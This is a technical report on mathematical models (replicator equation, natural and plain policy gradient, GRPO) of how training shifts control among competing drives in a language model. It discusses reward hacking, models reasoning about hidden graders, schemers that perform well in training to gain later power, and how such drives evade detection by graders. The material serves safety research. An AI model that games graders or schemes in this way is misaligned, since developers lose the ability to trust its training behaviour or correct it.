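# Replicator and multiplicative-weights models of competing drives in a model under training

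## What does it mean for drives inside one model to compete?

Replicator and multiplicative-weights models are mathematical descriptions of selection. In biology, they describe how the frequency of a type changes in a population when some types leave more offspring than others. In 2026, several groups of AI safety researchers applied the same kind of mathematics to a single language model under training. Here the types are drives, which are patterns of computation that push the model's actions toward some kind of outcome, such as working code or a high score. Training raises or lowers how much of the model's behaviour each drive controls. The researchers want to know whether training can give control to a drive that nobody intended, particularly one that performs well in training only because doing so serves some further aim.

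On OpenAI's alignment blog in March 2026, for example, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya described how o3, an older OpenAI model, behaved late in capabilities training, before any safety training. One test used an impossible software task to see whether the model would submit its work with a false claim of success. In the transcript they quote, the model considers whether hidden tests might run after it submits and whether they would catch its workaround. This kind of reasoning, about graders or oversight outside the task's scenario, appeared in 62.1% of attempts.

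It is natural to describe this as two drives taking turns, one working on the code and one working on the grader. It is also natural to say that they compete, since reasoning about graders and oversight became more common as that stage of training went on, in capability tests as well as alignment tests. But the 62.1% does not measure which drive was in charge. It counts the attempts in which the reasoning appeared, and written reasoning often fails to map cleanly onto the final action, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, point out. Nor is the pattern peculiar to o3. They cite an Anthropic figure for the newer Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor reading the network's internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. (The two percentages come from different measures and do not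 compare.)

### Episodes, rewards and shares

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and a grader, which may be a set of test cases, another model or a person, gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The policy is the rule the model follows at a given moment, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to each prompt. An episode is roughly one attempt. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Alex Mallen defines it more strictly as a set of actions that share a reward. If developers train a model to confess to cheating and score the confession separately, the confession is a separate episode, even if it is in the same transcript as the cheating.

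Most of the formal models assume a policy-gradient method, which estimates how the average reward would change with each parameter, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that raises it. In practice, the algorithm samples a batch of attempts and makes the actions in each one more or less likely, depending on whether the attempt scored above or below a baseline. More precisely, each action is judged by its return, the sum of the rewards that come after it, with later ones discounted. For language models, developers usually give one reward at the end, so every action in the episode gets the same credit, including the reasoning that came first. Reasoning about the grader can therefore become more likely even if no one scores it directly, as long as it occurs in episodes that score well.

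The formal models give each drive a logit, which can be any real number, and use the softmax function to turn the logits into shares. A drive's share is the probability that it controls an episode. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. If a task-solving drive has a logit of 2 and a grader-minded drive has a logit of 0, the exponentials are 7.39 and 1, so the shares are 0.88 and 0.12. If training raises the second logit from 0 to 1, the grader-minded drive's share rises from 0.12 to 0.27. The same increase in logit adds much less to a rare drive's share. If the grader-minded drive had started at a logit of −5, its share would have risen from 0.0009 to 0.0025.

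In both cases, though, the ratio of the second share to the first grows by the same factor, e. This is why much of the mathematics uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of one drive's share to its rival's. The log-odds equal the difference between the two logits, so adding the same number to both logits leaves the log-odds unchanged.

The reward advantage moves the shares. It is the average reward when one drive is in control minus the average reward when its rival is. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) gives an example in which faithful attempts at a set of coding tasks succeed 80% of the time and so earn 0.8 on average. A hack, meaning a way to collect the reward without doing the task, always works and earns 1, so the reward advantage of hacking is 0.2.

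Reinforcement-learning papers use "advantage" slightly differently, to mean how far an action's reward exceeds the policy's current average. That quantity shrinks as the action becomes common. With shares of 0.88 for faithful work and 0.12 for the hack, the average reward is about 0.82 and the hack's reward is 0.18 higher. When nearly every episode is a hack, the hack's reward is barely above average, though still 0.2 higher than the reward for faithful work.

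### The behavioral selection model

The worry that training might favour the wrong drive predates the equations. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) argued that training might produce a goal that makes good performance useful for gaining power later and then reinforce it, or might actively push a model toward such a goal as an easy way to improve its performance. He put the probability of this outcome at about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware model somewhat more capable than humans and trained by the standard methods of the time.

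Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, stated the underlying logic in general form in December 2025 as the behavioral selection model. Its unit is the "cognitive pattern", which this report calls a drive. A pattern may be active only in some contexts, and it need not resemble an ordinary goal. A habit of closing every open bracket would count. A pattern's influence is the degree to which the model would have acted differently without it. The central claim is that patterns gain influence through the behaviour they cause. To predict how a pattern will fare, one works out which actions it would lead the model to take, then traces how far the consequences of those actions in training would increase the pattern's own influence.

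Suppose a coding agent's reward is the number of test cases it passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network trained to judge answers. A drive to pass the correct tests earns a good deal of reward, but a drive to also pass the faulty tests and tailor answers to the reward model earns more. Sometimes a drive's success depends on what the agent is able to do. If the agent can edit its log files without changing the reward that the algorithm uses, a drive toward a high reward figure in the logs gains nothing from the edit. If the agent's best available option is to pass the tests, which raises both the logged figure and the actual reward, that drive gains as much as a drive toward reward itself.

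On this reasoning three rather different classes of drive do about as well as possible:

- Fitness-seekers aim, for its own sake, at influence over the deployed model or at something that closely causes it. Reward on the episode is the familiar example, but Redwood Research also describes drives toward the return on a single action and drives toward being deployed, whatever the reward.
- Schemers aim at something that would follow from having influence, such as a great many paperclips in the distant future. They perform well in training as a means to that.
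- Kludges are mixtures of narrow motives, each suited to some part of the training tasks. One might please the reward model while another hard-codes the answers to faulty tests.

The drive the developers wanted is missing from the list because it earns as much reward as the listed drives only if the reward is accurate. When disobeying an instruction earns more reward, training discourages following instructions.

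Some related terms cut across these classes. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will earn reward and acting to obtain it, whether for its own sake or for a further aim. Training-gaming, as used here, means performing well in training because that serves a further aim, such as being deployed unchanged. Carlsmith uses "training-gamer" more broadly, for a model that pursues reward for either reason. Reward hacking is a kind of behaviour and implies neither reward-seeking nor training-gaming. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a model has learned to mark difficult tests as skipped, which it can do without thinking about how the grader works.

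All three classes produce nearly the same actions in training, so training behaviour may not reveal which of them produced it. The difference matters after training, when a schemer would seek long-term power and a kludge might just keep its habits. Højmark and colleagues note the same difficulty for an aligned policy and a reward-seeking one, which can look identical while a grader is watching. Penalising bad behaviour may then teach the model only what the grader penalises. They try to address this by training two copies of a model on documents that imply opposite grader preferences and comparing their behaviour. Redwood Research discusses "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own training process in an isolated container. A drive toward reward on the current episode should, in theory, lead the model to set its reward to the maximum, whereas a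 drive toward deployment gives it reason to decline and avoid detection.

The classes do not match perfectly even in training. A schemer may give up reward when it sees another route to its goal, or may mistake a trap for a real opportunity, and it falls behind in either case. Mallen and Shlegeris use the term implicit priors for everything that affects the outcome apart from selection on behaviour. Different priors favour different classes. Schemers benefit because a great many long-term goals would lead to scheming, while fitness-seekers benefit because they can skip working out why reward serves a distant goal. Narrow habits need even less reasoning, and pretraining, the earlier stage in which the model learns to predict text, leaves dispositions of its own. Nobody has good estimates of how much each of these factors matters.

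Mallen and Shlegeris also listed several omissions from their basic picture. Developers test their models and retrain the ones they dislike, which adds a second round of selection with different criteria. Training may also be strongly path-dependent. For example, a model caught using a trick early on may never try it again, even if a subtler version would have earned reward. Mallen later added a larger caveat, that their picture leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might turn out to be the dominant cause of an AI's motives. If a capable system thinks over its aims and revises them, the rewards of past episodes may explain rather little of the result. The equations have the same gap because they describe only selection.

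### From the argument to a formula

Even where the verbal argument applies, it gives only the direction of change. In the coding example, it predicts that hacking will gain on faithful work because hacking earns 0.2 more, but not how fast. The hack might take over in a few hundred updates or need longer than any training run lasts. The starting shares matter a good deal. When Geodesic simulated the example with a low enough initial share for the hack, the policy learned the faithful solution first and turned to hacking only with further training, so a developer who stopped between those two stages would have seen the opposite of what the argument predicts.

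The verbal argument also doesn't supply thresholds. *Physics of RL* (2026), another toy model, classifies each episode as reward-seeking or not and examines how varied the training tasks must be before reward-seeking wins. Turning the argument into equations also required separating how well a drive performs now from how quickly it improves, which the behavioral selection model had not done. Finally, if two drives earn exactly the same reward, the verbal argument gives no reason for either to gain. We should expect near-ties if several classes of drive perform about equally well.

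Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, wrote down the simplest formal picture, which they regard as a clean special case of the behavioral selection model. For two drives it reads:

π(y | x) = w₁ π₁(y | x) + w₂ π₂(y | x)

Here x is a prompt, y is a complete answer, π₁ and π₂ are the policies the model would follow under each drive, and w₁ and w₂ are the shares, which come from two logits by the softmax function. One can read the formula as a lottery followed by a performance. At the start of an episode a weighted draw picks a drive, and that drive then produces the whole answer. If r₁ and r₂ are the average rewards that the two drives earn on the training tasks, the average reward of the mixture is

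J = w₁ r₁ + w₂ r₂ = r₁ + w₂ (r₂ − r₁)

The bracketed term is the second drive's reward advantage. In the coding example, where the hack is the second drive, J is 0.8 + 0.2 w₂, so each percentage point of share that moves to the hack raises the average reward by 0.002. Training increases J by changing the logits, and one way of measuring the steps gives the replicator equation from evolutionary biology.

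The formula also makes the problem of hidden motives precise. A drive enters J only through its share and its average reward in training, so two drives with equal rewards are interchangeable in J, even if they would behave differently outside training. Geodesic constructs such a pair, an aligned pattern and a misaligned one that complete the training task equally often and differ only on tasks outside training.

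This picture rests on four assumptions. First, the drives are fixed. Training changes how often each one takes control but not how it behaves once in control, and it creates no new drives, which excludes the case Carlsmith raised of training that turns a model into a schemer. Second, only one drive controls each episode, so drives never act jointly. Third, each drive has its own logit, which training can adjust without changing the others, whereas drives in a real network share parameters. Fourth, each drive's average reward stays constant, no matter how common that drive or its rival becomes.

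## When is a policy-gradient update the same as the replicator equation?

A policy-gradient update is the same as the replicator equation only when its steps are measured by how much the drives' shares change, as in a natural gradient. Under the replicator equation, each drive's share grows at a rate equal to its own reward minus the average reward. Policy-gradient training also tends to shift shares toward drives with higher rewards, but the plain gradient's steps are measured in logits, and rare drives respond to it much more slowly.

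The derivations start from the earlier mixture formula, extended to any number of drives. Drive i has logit zᵢ, share wᵢ and average reward rᵢ, so the mixture's average reward is R = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ. Barzdukas and colleagues prove their results in the limit of very small steps, where training becomes continuous in time.

### The plain gradient

Suppose drive i's logit rises slightly while the others stay put. Its own share then rises at the rate wᵢ(1 − wᵢ), and every other share wⱼ falls at the rate wᵢwⱼ. The effect on the average reward is therefore

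∂R/∂zᵢ = wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) rᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ wᵢ wⱼ rⱼ = wᵢ (rᵢ − R)

A plain gradient moves each logit at a speed equal to this slope:

dzᵢ/dt = wᵢ (rᵢ − R)

The right-hand side is the same as in the replicator equation, but the left-hand side is the rate of change of a logit, not of a share. This resemblance is probably one reason the two updates are confused. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, note the resemblance and suggest viewing a single policy-gradient learner as an evolving population of non-learners. This is fine as a picture, but the population does not evolve by the replicator equation.

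To get the speed of the shares, one has to go through the softmax function again. A share grows at a rate equal to the share itself times the difference between its own logit's speed and the share-weighted average speed of all the logits. Substituting the plain-gradient rule gives

dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ [ wᵢ (rᵢ − R) − Σⱼ wⱼ² (rⱼ − R) ]

whereas the replicator equation is

dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ (rᵢ − R)

A drive's share now enters the update twice. When the share is small, the drive's logit has little effect on the average reward, so the gradient barely changes the logit. Any change in the logit then has little effect on the share, again because the share is small.

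When there are only two drives and the second has a reward advantage of Δ = r₂ − r₁, the second drive's share grows at the rate w₁w₂Δ under the replicator equation and at 2(w₁w₂)²Δ under the plain gradient. Both rules move the shares in the same direction, but the plain gradient moves them at only 2w₁w₂ times the replicator speed. In the coding example, a hack with a share of 0.12 grows at about a fifth of the replicator speed, and a hack with a share of 0.001 grows at about one five-hundredth of it. A takeover that starts from a very small share therefore takes much longer under the plain gradient.

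The slower clock does not save the worse drives in the end. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that under the plain gradient the share of every drive with less than the maximum reward tends to zero. Their proof replaces each logit with its reciprocal coordinate, vᵢ = exp(−zᵢ), which is large when the drive is rare. In these coordinates the troublesome share factor cancels:

dvᵢ/dt = −(rᵢ − R) / Z, where Z = Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

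The gap between two drives' coordinates therefore changes at a rate proportional to the difference in their rewards. Most of the proof is spent showing that 1/Z, added up over time, grows without limit. The gap between a worse drive and the best one must then also grow without limit, which forces the worse drive's share to zero. If two drives earn the same reward, the gap between them stays fixed.

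### The natural gradient

A natural gradient also climbs the slope of expected reward, but it measures the size of a step by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For small changes, this is about half the sum of (change in wᵢ)²/wᵢ over all the drives. Moving a rare drive's logit adds little reward, but it also adds little KL divergence, because the shares hardly change. Both quantities shrink in proportion to the drive's share, so the share drops out of the calculation.

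In matrix form, let F be the matrix with wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) on its diagonal and −wᵢwⱼ everywhere else. F has two roles. It is the Fisher information matrix, which gives the squared distance produced by a small change in the logits. It is also the table of softmax derivatives, which turns changes in logits into changes in shares. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) includes a short proof that the two matrices are identical. If r is the list of rewards, the plain gradient is F r. A natural gradient multiplies this by the inverse of F, leaving r alone:

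dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ

Strictly, F has no inverse, because adding the same number to every logit changes no share. The rule therefore fixes the logit speeds only up to a constant common to all the drives, which softmax removes. Multiplying these logit speeds by F gives the speeds of the shares, F r. Its entries are wᵢ(rᵢ − R), so the shares follow the replicator equation exactly. Under the plain gradient, the logits move at F r, so the shares move at F² r.

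### Multiplicative weights

Real training takes finite steps. If a natural-gradient update has step size η, each logit rises by ηrᵢ and the new shares are

wᵢ′ = wᵢ exp(η rᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ exp(η rⱼ)

This is the multiplicative-weights rule, also known as Hedge or exponential weights. It multiplies each share by a factor that rises with the share's reward, and the denominator rescales the shares so that they sum to one. If the rewards are constant, the factors compound, so n steps of size η give exactly the shares on the replicator curve at time nη, however large η is. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, a 2012 survey by Sanjeev Arora, Elad Hazan and Satyen Kale, describes the many fields in which researchers found the rule independently. The survey's basic version uses a linear factor instead of the exponential, which makes almost no difference when steps are small.

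The same update also solves an optimisation problem. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write it as a choice of new shares q that maximises

Σᵢ qᵢ rᵢ − (1/η) KL(q ‖ w)

The first term is the expected reward, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the current shares w. At the maximum, the logarithm of qᵢ/wᵢ equals ηrᵢ plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the multiplicative-weights update. A smaller η makes the penalty heavier and the step shorter.

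This penalty is easy to mistake for another that developers often add, which ties the model to a frozen copy of its starting point. The penalty in multiplicative weights resets after every update, so it limits the speed of change but not the total distance. A penalty tied to the starting point limits the total distance. Suppose its strength is γ. For two drives under the natural gradient, the log-odds then obey

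d(log-odds)/dt = Δ − γ (log-odds − starting log-odds)

and come to rest once they have shifted by Δ/γ. In the coding example, the hack starts with log-odds of −2 and a reward advantage of 0.2. With γ = 0.1 the shift is 2, so training stops at equal shares. Multiplicative weights would carry on until the hack had nearly everything.

The terminology is also confusing, because Rad and colleagues call the update with the resetting penalty "GRPO with KL regularization," while the KL penalty in actual GRPO runs is often the kind that doesn't reset. GRPO is a widely used method that compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt and divides the differences by the spread of those rewards. In one of their GRPO experiments, for instance, Barzdukas and colleagues used a penalty of strength 0.04 tied to the model from before reinforcement learning.

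### Regret and the cost of starting rare

Multiplicative weights comes with a guarantee about regret, which is the total reward that one fixed drive would have earned if it had always been in control, minus the total that the mixture actually earned. In continuous time the guarantee takes one line. Dividing the replicator equation by wᵢ shows that the logarithm of a drive's share grows at the rate rᵢ − R. Adding this up from time 0 to time T gives

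regret against drive i = ln wᵢ(T) − ln wᵢ(0) ≤ ln(1/wᵢ(0))

because no share can exceed one. The argument never assumes that rewards stay constant, so the bound holds even if they change during training. For finite steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the classic bound after T steps is

regret ≤ ln(1/wᵢ(0)) / η + ηT/8

The first term accounts for the reward the mixture loses while a good drive that started rare is still growing, and the second accounts for the loss from moving in finite steps. Because the first term depends on the logarithm of the starting share, it is 2.1/η for a drive that starts at 0.12 and only about three times as large, 7.0/η, for one that starts at 0.0009, which is more than a hundred times rarer. If N drives start with equal shares, the logarithm becomes ln N, and a well-chosen η makes the whole bound proportional to √(T ln N). The average reward lost per step then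 shrinks toward zero as T grows.

The plain gradient has no comparable protection when rewards change. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with a game of matching pennies. The learner wins a point for matching the opponent's coin and loses one otherwise. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails from then on. Even with full information about the payoffs and a step size tuned to each game length, the plain gradient's regret grew roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. Adding a third action that always lost made its regret grow in direct proportion to the number of rounds. Hedge's regret stayed nearly constant. The share factor explains the difference. By the time the opponent switches, the learner rarely plays tails, so the logit for tails climbs slowly even though tails is now the best choice. A plain-gradient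 run would probably show a similar delay if developers repaired a faulty grader halfway through and the drive they wanted had already become rare.

"Neural Replicator Dynamics" proposes a one-line change to the policy gradient. The ordinary update multiplies each action's advantage by the gradient of its probability. The new update uses the gradient of the action's logit instead, skipping the softmax. With a single decision, one adjustable number per action and full information about payoffs, it is identical to Hedge. In a neural network, it amounts to a natural gradient at the final softmax and a plain gradient everywhere else, which avoids inverting a Fisher matrix for the whole network. In three card games, networks trained this way approached equilibrium faster than plain-gradient networks, including when the researchers reversed the rewards partway through. A language model's final softmax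 chooses among tokens rather than drives, so the same change would not necessarily make the drives follow the replicator equation.

### Older routes to the same equation

Biologists Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced the replicator equation in 1978 to describe how strategies spread through a population whose members play a game against one another. In 1979, Siavash Shahshahani introduced a way to measure distance between populations that weights each squared change in frequency by the inverse of that frequency. Adding one percentage point to a type at 1% counts fifty times as much as adding it to a type at 50%. When rewards are constant, the replicator equation follows the steepest path to a higher average reward under this measure. The Shahshahani metric is the same as the Fisher metric in statistics, so this path is also the one the natural gradient follows. Barzdukas and colleagues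 recommend Marc Harper's 2009 paper, *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory*, for an explanation of this link.

Economists reached the equation through a model of habit. John Cross proposed in 1973 that a person who tries an option and receives a payoff u between 0 and 1 becomes more likely to choose it again, in proportion to u. Applied to drives, with a small step size α, the rule adds αu(1 − wᵢ) to the share of the drive that was in control and subtracts αuwⱼ from each of the others. Drive i is in control with probability wᵢ, so the expected change in its share is

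wᵢ · α rᵢ (1 − wᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ · α rⱼ wᵢ

= α wᵢ (rᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼ rⱼ) = α wᵢ (rᵢ − R)

This is a small replicator step. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved the corresponding limit theorem in 1997. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states it, the random process converges to the replicator solution over any fixed, finite stretch of time as α shrinks. The theorem does not establish how chance might affect the process over unlimited time.

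Cross's rule also shows where the plain gradient differs from the replicator equation. When an observer can tell which drive produced an answer, a sampled policy-gradient update raises that drive's logit by αu(1 − wᵢ) and lowers each other drive's logit by αuwⱼ. Cross's rule applies the same changes directly to the shares, but the plain gradient applies them to the logits, so the softmax function introduces an extra factor of the share.

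Multiplicative weights also closely parallels Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood (the probability it gave to the evidence) and then rescales. Multiplicative weights does the same to each drive's share, with exp(ηrᵢ) in place of the likelihood. With η = 1, each update in the coding example shifts the odds toward the hack by a factor of exp(0.2), or 1.22, just as a piece of evidence favouring one hypothesis by 1.22 to 1 would. The parallel is only formal, since a high reward is not evidence that a drive is the one the developers wanted. Still, like a hypothesis with a prior of zero, a drive with a share of zero can never recover. Similarly, in Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO, training cannot create a kind of solution that the policy never samples.

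Bayes' rule also appears in the plain gradient. In practice the algorithm has only an answer and a reward, with no record of which drive was in control. Differentiating the logarithm of the mixture formula shows that the credit to drive i's logit is the reward times the amount by which the probability that drive i produced the answer, given the answer, exceeds the drive's prior share. Under a natural gradient, an answer that two drives were equally likely to give doesn't change the odds between them.

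 If every drive was equally likely to give the answer, the two probabilities are equal and no logit moves, however high the reward.

### One step with three drives

The rules can differ in more than speed once there are three drives. In the coding example, the third could be a careless drive that submits code without checking it and earns 0.2 on average. If the careless drive starts with a share of 0.30, the faithful drive with 0.65 and the hack with 0.05, the average reward is 0.63. The table gives the shares after one update of size 1 under each rule.

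| Drive | Reward | Starting share | Plain gradient | Natural gradient (multiplicative weights) | Cross's rule, expected step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.2 | 0.3000 | 0.2534 | 0.1880 | 0.1710 |
| Faithful | 0.8 | 0.6500 | 0.6976 | 0.7423 | 0.7605 |
| Hack | 1.0 | 0.0500 | 0.0489 | 0.0697 | 0.0685 |

The natural gradient and Cross's rule give nearly the same result, and they would agree more closely with smaller steps. Both raise the hack's share by more than a third. The plain gradient lowers it, even though the hack earns the highest reward of the three drives. It raises the hack's logit by 0.0185 but the faithful drive's by 0.1105, because the faithful drive is thirteen times as common. A drive loses share when its logit rises by less than the share-weighted average, which here is 0.034.

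In *On the Evolutionary Dynamics of Soft-Max Policy Gradient in Multi-Agent Games* (2022), Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues call such starting points bad initialisations and work out exactly where they lie. From any of them, the plain gradient first moves toward a worse option, then turns and converges on the best one. This does not happen when the shares start equal, and it cannot happen with only two drives, because the better drive's share then always rises. An early fall in a rare drive's share during training is therefore weak evidence that the drive earns less.

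They also describe the plain gradient as the replicator equation for a different game, in which drive i's payoff is wᵢ(rᵢ − R) instead of rᵢ. In the example, these altered payoffs are 0.1105 for the faithful drive and 0.0185 for the hack, a ratio of about six to one. The altered payoffs depend on how common each drive is, even when the real rewards do not, so the plain gradient introduces a frequency dependence that favours drives that are already common and have above-average rewards.

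### The replicator form as an idealisation

Several papers from 2026 use the replicator equation while acknowledging that ordinary training does not follow it. In *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026) study language models that produce text by gradually removing noise, and ask why training concentrates on a few of the many paths to a correct answer. They derive both the replicator equation and the equations for ordinary training, and choose the replicator form because it has a simple exact solution, calling it "an idealized simplification of the actual logit dynamics". Barzdukas and colleagues describe the plain gradient as a "warped" version of the replicator equation. A table in Garrido-Merchán's monograph, however, lists softmax policy gradient as the counterpart of multiplicative weights, although the match is exact only for the natural-gradient form.

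Hennes and colleagues showed that the plain gradient can still be derived from the replicator equation in two stages. The first stage computes the shares that a small replicator step would produce, and the second takes a single gradient step on the logits toward those shares. This gradient step falls short of the target shares, and it falls furthest short for rare drives.

The idealisation is harmless for predicting which drive eventually wins when one earns strictly more reward than the rest, because the same drive wins under both the plain gradient and the replicator equation. It is unreliable for predicting speed. Once the winner has most of the share, the ratio of its share to a single rival's grows exponentially under the replicator equation but only linearly under the plain gradient, at a rate of about 2Δ. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that the higher-reward option gains exponentially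 on its rivals under both rules, which is wrong for the plain gradient.

GRPO falls between the replicator equation and the plain policy gradient. Suppose a grader correctly marks each answer right or wrong, and let w be the share of wrong answers. If we ignore constant factors and treat right and wrong answers as two single types, w falls at the rate w(1 − w) under the replicator equation and [w(1 − w)]² under the plain gradient. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which here is the square root of w(1 − w), so Rad and colleagues find a rate of [w(1 − w)]^1.5. Late in training, w then falls as 1/t², or as 1/t if the grader sometimes rejects correct answers. They also find that, with small enough steps, neither GRPO's standard correction for answers sampled from a slightly older policy nor its cap on that correction changes these rates to leading order.

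## How quickly does a rare drive with a reward advantage spread?

Under the replicator equation, a drive that starts in one episode in a million takes only three times as long to reach half of all episodes as a drive that starts in one in a hundred. Under the plain gradient, the rarer drive takes more than nine thousand times as long. An unintended drive would probably be rare when training begins, so the update rule largely determines whether its reward advantage can matter in a run of realistic length. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the best drive eventually wins, but they do not give a rate.

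If two drives have constant average rewards, training needs only one adjustable number, the log-odds z = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of the better drive. Its starting share is p₀ and its reward advantage is s. Rad and colleagues set up their basic model this way. The earlier formulas gave each drive its own logit. With two logits, a plain gradient pushes them in opposite directions and the log-odds move twice as fast, so the plain-gradient and GRPO times below would be half as long. The replicator times would not change, because a natural gradient doesn't depend on which numbers describe the shares.

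### From one in a million to one half

Under the replicator equation the log-odds rise at the constant rate s. While the drive is rare, its share grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69/s units of time. It reaches one half at

T = ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) / s

Under the plain gradient the log-odds rise at the rate s p(1 − p), and the share grows at

dp/dt = s [p(1 − p)]²

For a rare drive this is roughly sp². The percentage growth rate is therefore sp, which is tiny when p is tiny. With s = 1, a drive at one in a million needs 500,000 units of time to reach two in a million, but fewer than five to go from a quarter to a half. Integrating the equation gives

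T = [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)] / s

The first term dominates for a rare drive, so the time is close to 1/(sp₀).

GRPO's division by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, speeds up the plain gradient by a factor of 1/σ:

dp/dt = s [p(1 − p)]² / σ

If an attempt succeeds exactly when the better drive is in control, then s = 1 and σ = √(p(1 − p)), which gives the power of 1.5 that Rad and colleagues found:

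dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]^1.5

Its solution reaches one half at T = 2(1 − 2p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)), or about 2/√p₀ for a rare drive. The table gives the times for s = 1 and a learning rate of 1, including GRPO with groups of eight answers.

| Starting share | Replicator | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of 8 | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 20 | 44 | 108 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 200 | 3,791 | 10,017 |
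| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 2,000 | 377,982 | 1,000,027 |

The times in the table are not predictions of how many updates a real run would need. They depend on the learning rate for the log-odds, which nobody sets directly in a neural network. A rate of 0.01 would make every time a hundred times longer. Comparing the columns also assumes that this rate is the same for each rule.

### Why GRPO's faster growth is fragile

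The power of 1.5 depends on the common drive always failing. If the common drive succeeds with probability a, then σ approaches the constant √(a(1 − a)) as the better drive becomes rare, rather than shrinking with p. Dividing by a constant changes the speed of growth but not the power, which is 2 again. The power of 1.5 applies only once the rare drive accounts for most of the successes.

In the coding example, a is 0.8, so σ starts near 0.4. Dividing by σ makes the hack spread 2.5 times as fast as under the plain gradient. Starting from a share of one in 10,000, the hack takes about 20,000 units of time to spread under GRPO with large groups, compared with 50,000 under the plain gradient and 46 under the replicator equation.

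An experiment by Rad and colleagues gives some support to this account of early growth. They trained a small language model on coding problems while randomly flipping some of the grader's verdicts. In one setting the grader rejected 70% of correct programs but never accepted a wrong one. In another it accepted 70% of wrong programs but never rejected a correct one, so a correct program had a reward advantage of 0.3 in both settings. After two passes through the training data, accuracy had risen from about 12.8% to 16.0% in the first setting and to 14.6% in the second.

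The early-growth formula fits this difference better than the end-of-training formulas that Rad and colleagues connect it to, which wrongly predict a faster finish when the grader never rejects correct answers. At 12.8% accuracy, σ is about 0.19 in the setting with no false acceptances and 0.44 in the other, so the same advantage should initially produce more than twice the speed in the first setting. The observed gains were 3.2 and 1.8 percentage points, respectively. This comparison is rough because accuracy is an average over problems of very different difficulty.

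Small groups also bring back the power of 2, even if the common drive always fails. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the exact update for a group of G answers of which k succeed. Its size is √(k(G − k))/G. A group with no successes, or with nothing but successes, contributes nothing, and they call such a group silent. When p is far below 1/G, nearly every group is silent and almost all the rest contain exactly one success. Such a group occurs with probability close to Gp and contributes √(G − 1)/G, so the average push on the log-odds is

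p √(G − 1)

The plain gradient's push is p, so groups of 8 multiply the speed by at most √7, or about 2.6, which is why their column stays so close to the plain gradient. To follow the faster law from a share of one in a million, GRPO would need groups of well over a million answers.

The division can still help considerably with behaviour that is uncommon but not extremely rare. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with its own logit and a starting success rate drawn from real mathematics problems. After 150 updates with groups of eight, the hardest quarter of prompts averaged a success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under a version without the division. The simulation did not include the parameters that prompts share in a language model.

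### Other ways of weighting success

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, put several of these rules into one framework. They consider graders that mark answers right or wrong, and show that each algorithm climbs some increasing function h of the success probability. If success depends entirely on which drive is in control, the log-odds rise at the rate

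h′(p) · p(1 − p)

The ordinary policy gradient has h(p) = p. For GRPO with large groups, h(p) is 2 arcsin √p, whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Training only on correct answers gives approximately ln p, and dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives approximately the log-odds. The log-odds produces the replicator equation exactly, and ln p also produces exponential growth while the drive is rare. Davis and Recht see no reason in principle to prefer one function over another, since all have the same maximum on a single question. But the choice could matter a great deal for a rare drive in a run of limited length.

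Exponential growth requires many samples when p is very small. A method that trains on correct answers must first find some, and with a fixed number of samples per update it usually finds none, so the expected push is again proportional to p. One could keep sampling until a correct answer appears, which takes 1/p samples on average. The number of updates would then depend only on the logarithm of 1/p₀, but the total number of samples would still grow in proportion to 1/p₀. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for language models, includes a milder version that discards silent groups and samples replacements. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, this was the fastest of the three methods but required 3.5 times as much sampling.

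The speed of spread also depends on how completely the algorithm solves each optimisation problem before collecting new answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses an idealised GRPO that, at each iteration, finds the exact best policy given the standardised rewards and a KL penalty of strength β relative to a reference model. Ignoring a small constant that prevents division by zero, the new log-odds equal the reference log-odds plus 1/(β√(p(1 − p))), where p is the drive's current share. For a drive at one in a hundred and β = 1, this adds about 10 to log-odds of −4.6, taking the share above 99% in one iteration. The jump is larger for rarer drives. Small gradient steps don't produce such a jump, and it requires exact knowledge of the rewards of a drive that may never appear in the samples.

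### Guarantees and traps

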